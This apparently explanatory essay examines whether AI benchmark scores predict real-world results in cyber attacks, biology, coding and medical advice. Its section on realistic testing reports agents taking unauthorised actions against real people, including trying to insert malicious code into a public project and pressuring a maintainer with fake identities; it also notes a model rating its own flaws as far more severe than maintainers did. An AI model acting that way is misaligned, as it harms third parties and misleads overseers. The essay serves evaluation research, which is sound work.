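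The lack of defenders is probably the biggest gap. If a security team had a 10% chance each hour of noticing and stopping an attack, an attack of GPT-6.2 Astra's median length would succeed about 20% of the time, and one of GPT-6 Astra's median length about 1% of the time. The 10% is invented, and an agent that knew about the team might behave more cautiously. But the example shows that two models with the same perfect score could perform very differently against a defended network.

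Testers have begun to add defenders. In the better of two sessions reported in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), an attacking agent took over 11 of the 13 machines it discovered on a simulated company network in just over four hours. The paper also used AI models as defenders, which in one arrangement kept every flag from the attacker. AISI said in April that it planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time response, both of which Zero Energy lacks.

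### What does 12 out of 12 show?

If a model's true success rate on Zero Energy is *p*, its chance of succeeding in 12 independent runs out of 12 is *p*¹². That chance is 5% when *p* is about 78%:

0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78

With 95% confidence (one-sided), GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this network in this set-up is above about 78%. For GPT-6 Astra, which succeeded in 11 out of 11 runs, the lower bound is 76%. These are strong results from so few runs, but they don't show that GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeds. If it failed one time in ten, it would still have a 28% chance of a perfect record.

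The formula gives a very different bound for the share of *similar networks* the model could break into. AISI tested one network, so the exponent is 1/1 and the lower bound is 5%. A thousand successes on Zero Energy would raise the bound for that network to 99.7%, but the bound for similar networks would still be 5%. To raise the bound for similar networks to 78%, AISI would have to build 12 different networks and see the model break into all of them. Even the 5% bound assumes that AISI picked its network at random from the ones people care about, which it did not do.

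The real uncertainty is narrower than 5% to 100%, because a model that can devise new techniques against one well-configured network can probably do so against some others. But that inference depends on how the model succeeded and how similar the networks are, and extra runs add little to it. All 12 successful runs may also have relied on the same weakness, in which case fixing it could make every run fail.

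### Many real targets

Irregular's FrontierCyber has 226 challenges instead of one network, and its targets are real, current software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* explains that each challenge gives the model a goal that testers can verify, but has no planted flaw or set route. Depending on the challenge, the model may have to find a new flaw or exploit a known one in a realistic configuration.

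GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38%), and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). If these challenges were a random sample of similar ones, the 95% interval for GPT-6 Astra's success rate would be about 32% to 44%. Its success rate was far lower than on Zero Energy, but this result is a much better basis for predicting how the model would do against a new target of the same kind.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
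|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels didn't predict the models' success well. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. A target's difficulty is hard to predict when nobody knows what flaws it has. Some challenges may have no solution, so the highest possible score is unknown. The Elite result is also based on few challenges, since the published rates imply there are at most about 30.

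A test on real software can still be easier than a real attack. GPT-6 Astra ran its own code in a common browser, but Irregular had turned off the sandbox, which separates web content from the rest of the computer. The sandbox is normally on, and an attacker would need a second flaw to get past it.

Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra on 22 short challenges. The model succeeded every time at simulated network attacks and at finding and exploiting flaws. It scored 52% at evading defences, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With so few challenges, the test could have missed an improvement in evasion, but the scores are another reason to be careful about applying the Zero Energy result to networks that people are monitoring.

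Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". AISI said its results supported OpenAI's view that the model had reached the Critical threshold. These conclusions are easier to reconcile because a model can meet OpenAI's definition either by being able to exploit new flaws in many real systems or by being able to carry out a new kind of attack. FrontierCyber is closer to testing the first ability, and Zero Energy the second. The case for Critical looks stronger on the second, although it rests on one simulated network without a security team.

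### The risks of a realistic test

Realistic tests can also endanger people outside the test. In July 2026, AISI compared two cyber ranges in 122 runs with seven models. The agents had open access to the internet, as a human attacker would, and AISI had turned off the developers' misuse filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules, but agents also took unauthorised actions in some runs where they had the instructions they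 needed.

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that AISI then tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reassessed how it designs them. AISI was able to resume most testing by 1 October, and it tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy that November. The restrictions make another incident less likely, but they may also prevent an agent from downloading tools that a real attacker could get. Scores from before and after the change may therefore not be comparable, even for the same model on the same range.

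## Do high scores predict performance outside the test?

Even Zero Energy, a network that AISI built for models to attack, is still a test. To establish criterion validity, researchers have to compare scores with results outside the test, such as whether people finish an experiment or whether maintainers fix the flaws a model finds. So far, those results are often less impressive than the scores.

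There are three common explanations for such a gap. The real task may differ from the test, because answering a question about an experiment isn't the same as doing the experiment. In that case, a more realistic test helps. The person using the model may limit the results, for instance by leaving out information or ignoring good advice, and then a test that includes users helps. Or the models in the study may be old by the time the results appear, in which case the gap may already have closed and the study has to be repeated.

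### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without AI help. Zhang and colleagues, from Scale AI and SecureBio, gave novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, using AI for some and only the internet for others. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did longer coding tasks either with AI or without it. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4.

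Novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with an expert baseline, they also beat experts who had only the internet. The 4.16 is hard to interpret as a simple ratio of scores, since the largest increase on any one test was about fourfold. It may be a ratio of odds, in which case someone who would score 30% without AI would score about 64% with it. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so even on written tests, how people used the models limited the results.

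The laboratory trial gave much less support to the idea that benchmark skill carries over outside the test. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to work with AI and the internet or with the internet alone. The research organisation Active Site ran the trial over eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked without instruction on tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus. The AI group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off.

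The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The AI group did better than the internet group on less demanding measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3%, and they succeeded about six days sooner on average. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis devised after the main results, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62). A modest benefit is therefore likely, but the trial doesn't establish one.

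Both studies used much the same models from mid-2025, so the age of the models can't explain why the results disagree. But the tasks were very different. In the laboratory, people had to handle equipment and judge by eye whether cells were healthy, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models also often recommended the wrong materials on one task, so the AI group made its first requests sooner but was no more likely to request the right materials.

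The participants differed too. Some of Zhang and colleagues' novices had experience testing models or writing prompts, while Hong and colleagues gave theirs a four-hour course. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues found no sign that heavier users did better at growing cells, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large benefit (odds ratio 1.39, interval 0.71 to 2.73).

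Differences in how often people succeed without AI also explain part of the disagreement. If 55% of people succeed at a task without AI, even perfect help can raise the success rate at most about 1.8-fold. A fourfold gain is possible only on tasks that people usually fail without AI.

### Does AI save developers time?

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first trial with software developers. Sixteen developers, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years, listed 246 real tasks that took about two hours each. The researchers decided at random whether to allow AI on each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor.

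Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with an interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economics experts had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%.

At the time, the best models could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified by themselves. These scores don't contradict the trial, because a model can fix many problems alone without saving time for someone who could fix them anyway. Suppose a task takes a developer 120 minutes, and trying AI first takes 70 minutes of prompting, waiting and checking. If AI fails half the time and the developer then has to start again without it, the average task takes 130 minutes.

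These developers also knew their code well, and their projects had high standards that a model may not meet. Inexperience with the tools may have contributed, since only 44% of them had used Cursor before.

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, by which time more developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
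|---|---|---|
| 10 from the first trial | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| 47 new recruits | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

METR considers these figures very weak evidence because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it, and some potential participants refused to join. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. The missing people and tasks are probably the ones that benefit most from AI, so the true time saving is likely to be larger. Better models or more practice with AI may have turned the original slowdown into a saving, but the trial can't separate the two effects.

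Asking developers how much time they save would be cheaper than running a trial, but the first trial showed that their estimates can be very wrong. In a May post about its own survey, METR (2026) calls surveys "flawed but useful" and warns that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

### Would maintainers accept the fixes?

A fix that passes SWE-bench's tests may still be of no use to the project. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 fixes written by GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nearly all the fixes had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each one.

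The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. On average, their acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test score, with a 95% interval of about 19 to 30 points. Some rejected fixes broke other code or didn't solve the problem, so the tests should have failed them. Other audits of SWE-bench have found the same kind of error. Other rejected fixes worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The tests don't check for those faults, so even perfect tests of what the code does would leave part of the gap.

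METR doesn't conclude that the models are incapable of writing acceptable fixes. The models had one attempt each, while a human developer would normally get comments and try again. Better prompts might also solve many of the style problems.

The maintainers' decisions were inconsistent. METR mixed in 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%. But with 47 fixes, the 68% could plausibly be between 55% and 81%, which would put the adjusted score between 42% and 62%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty.

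METR also found that acceptance was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. This difference is much weaker evidence than the gap itself, because it shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR looked only at models that were the best available at release.

### Medical advice for the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, with 1,298 UK adults. Participants read descriptions of symptoms, named conditions that might be relevant and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had written the ten scenarios and decided the correct answers. Three groups were each given one model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all released in 2024. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches or their own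 knowledge.

The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when working alone, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as those of people using the models (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, while people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

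The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of their conversations with users, compared with 95% when they had the whole scenario. Users often left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message was incomplete. Users' final answers included a relevant condition even less often, by at least another 34 percentage points. The models made about 2.2 suggestions per conversation, only a third of them correct, and users were not good at picking out the correct ones.

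The users aren't solely to blame for this, since a good doctor asks about missing symptoms and doesn't hide the likely diagnosis among unlikely ones. Medical training doesn't necessarily remove the bottleneck. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with AI did only slightly better than doctors without it, and worse than the AI alone.

The study also examined whether tests without human users would have predicted these results. For each scenario, it compared users' results with the model's score on matching questions from a medical exam benchmark. The two were largely uncorrelated, and in several cases the model scored above 80% while users scored below 20%. Simulated patients, played by a language model, did better than the real participants and predicted their results only weakly.

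This is good evidence that a health service can't use an exam score to predict how well the public will do with a model. It is much weaker evidence on whether people would get better help from a higher-scoring model, because the comparison covered only three models.

### Hacking a live network

Security researchers have come closer to testing a benchmark against the real job. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared how well ten professionals and several AI agents found flaws in a university network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers asked the professionals to work for at least ten hours and counted only the agents' first ten hours. Each flaw earned points for its severity and technical difficulty.

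The best agent came second overall and found nine valid flaws. It used a mixture of models in ARTEMIS, a harness that the researchers had built to divide up the work and keep going for many hours. Lin and colleagues also give Cybench scores for some of the models and harnesses, which allows a direct comparison:

| Model and harness | Cybench | Points on the live network |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 in ARTEMIS | 48.6% | 53.2 |
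| GPT-5 in CyAgent | 45.9% | 19.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 in CyAgent | 35% | 23.6 |

GPT-5's Cybench scores with ARTEMIS and CyAgent probably differ by a single task, but on the live network it earned almost three times as many points with ARTEMIS as with CyAgent. CyAgent stopped after less than two hours, which is a much greater limitation on a network with thousands of machines than on a short puzzle. Claude Sonnet 4 scored much lower than GPT-5 on Cybench in the same harness but slightly higher on the network. That small reversal could be chance, since the table compares one live session per row, but the effect of the harness is harder to dismiss as chance.

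A person can also make up for a model's weaknesses. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, gave 40 people eight hours to test a simulated network for flaws. They formed 20 pairs with similar experience and randomly gave one member of each pair Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. People with AI found more valid flaws and reached more machines, although the highest individual score went to someone without it. Working alone with the same time limit, the agent never gained a foothold on an internal machine. The researchers had chosen the model partly for its strong CyberGym score, so a good result at reproducing known flaws didn't mean that it could get through a network unaided. (They report only one run of the agent alone.)

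The assisted testers also attacked more machines that they had no permission to touch. Such attacks could be reason enough to reject a tool that scored very well on a benchmark, but a count of flaws found would not include them.

### AI-found flaws in real software

AI has found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, which is the strongest evidence that it can do so outside tests. It is less clear how much of this is due to the newest models. In its June 2026 review of Claude Mythos Preview, Epoch AI concluded that the model was clearly better than earlier ones at exploiting flaws, but that the evidence on finding them was mixed, partly because spending on searching for flaws had also risen.

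Companies with early access to Mythos Preview were mostly enthusiastic. Mozilla judged the model to be as good as elite security researchers, and Palo Alto Networks said that models of this kind had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. However, the security startup AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it in a large program, so both claims can be true. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in this area is mainly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious.

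The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a government trial in which nine public organisations spent a month using AI models to search their published code for weaknesses. They produced 407 findings. The tokens cost £13,000, or about £32 per finding, but that excludes the time staff spent building the tools and checking the results. The 407 findings also include weaknesses that the organisations already knew about and had protected against in other ways.

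The teams found that how they set up a model mattered more than which leading model they used, which fits the results from the university network. If that holds generally, small benchmark differences between leading models will be a poor guide to which one finds more flaws in practice. However, the trial had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of the 407 flaws a team without AI would have found.

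Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws that its models find in open-source software. Openwall (2026), a security project, preserved the figures from May, which Anthropic (2026) has since updated:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |

By November the models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94.2% of those. That rate may not apply to the other 31,590, because Anthropic gives priority to flaws that look serious. A confirmed flaw may also have been reported already, or the maintainers may not think it worth fixing. Maintainers also received reports of 3,225 flaws that the outside firms hadn't checked.

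The other reports may still be correct even though few fixes have been made, because fixes take time and Anthropic says human review limits how fast it can report flaws. The number of fixes therefore depends on the maintainers' capacity as well as the models' skill, so it lags behind the models' success and can understate it.

*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) is more critical. Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, examined Anthropic's records about five months after the project began. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Claude may still be better at this than earlier models, as Epoch AI suggests, but its own ratings are a poor measure of its success. Garrity also found that Anthropic's summary page listed 421 fixed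 flaws while its detailed ledger showed only 202, and that 18 flaws had been fixed before Anthropic reported them.

None of these records show how many flaws the models missed, or whether a model with a higher benchmark score finds more.

### How much does a disappointing trial prove?

A common reply to disappointing trials is that real-world studies are slow, small and narrow, so failing to find an effect is weak evidence that none exists. For the laboratory trial, this is a good argument. Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of people to finish the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it, a ratio of about 2.1. So few people finished that the final interval for the ratio, 0.24 to 2.62, includes the effect they had designed the trial to detect. To have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, they would have needed about 425 people in each group, more than five times as many as they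 had.

Many earlier laboratory studies were even smaller. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with OpenAI's o1, was too small to produce statistically significant results.

The reply works less well against the medical trial, which collected 600 responses from each group and found that people using AI were significantly worse at naming medical conditions. It doesn't work against METR's first trial, whose confidence interval excludes any time saving. Both trials found an effect, though both are narrow, and a new developer on an unfamiliar project might have had a very different experience.

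Both also used models that are now old, which is probably the best reason not to apply their results to current models. But dismissing a trial because newer models have higher benchmark scores is circular, since the trial is meant to test whether higher scores matter. GPT-5.6 Sol beat o3 by about ten points on the Virology Capabilities Test, but nobody knows how much that difference would help a novice in a laboratory.

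A null result offers especially little reassurance when the skill being tested is dangerous. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their trial as a worst-case estimate, because better tools or more practised users could get more out of the same models.

### What would a good security study need?

To test whether hacking benchmarks predict a model's skill at finding unknown flaws, researchers would first have to define the outcome, such as the number of new flaws that maintainers confirm for a given budget, and penalise false alarms. Maintainers should rate the flaws because neither the model nor its developer is a neutral judge, and they should do so without knowing who or what found them.

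The study would need many models with a wide range of benchmark scores. With 20 models and a correlation of 0.7 between benchmark and outcome, the 95% confidence interval would still run from about 0.37 to 0.87. Every model should use the same harness on the benchmark and on the real code, and some should repeat the tests in a second harness. Otherwise readers could mistake the effect of a harness like ARTEMIS for the model's skill.

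The study would also need many targets, preferably recent programs that no AI has searched. Assigning them at random would stop one model from getting all the easy ones. To estimate how many flaws everyone missed, researchers could have two teams search some of the same programs. If one team finds 30 flaws, the other finds 20, and 10 of those are the same, the usual estimate of the total is 30 × 20 / 10, or 60. This assumes that the teams search independently, which two agents running the same model probably don't.

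The outcome itself has to be reliable. In testing theory, the correlation that researchers can expect to observe is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the benchmark × reliability of the outcome)

If the outcome has a reliability of 0.5, even a perfect benchmark will correlate with it at only about 0.71. This matters in practice because METR's maintainers rejected a third of the fixes their own projects had accepted. Having several people judge each flaw would help.

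To find out whether users limit a model's performance, the researchers should compare people alone, models alone and people with models, as Yu and Zhang's team did. They should include novices and professionals, because a tool that helps professionals may not help novices. If the work involves live systems, they also need permission, a record of every action outside the agreed scope, and someone who can stop an agent. Lin and colleagues had a researcher watching the agents at all times while the university's IT staff monitored the network.

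A study on this scale could easily take a year. The researchers could keep its results useful for longer by repeating a smaller version whenever an important model comes out, including one of the original models each time. If the old model finds as many flaws as before, the new targets are probably about as hard as the old ones, and a better result from the new model is more likely to reflect real progress.
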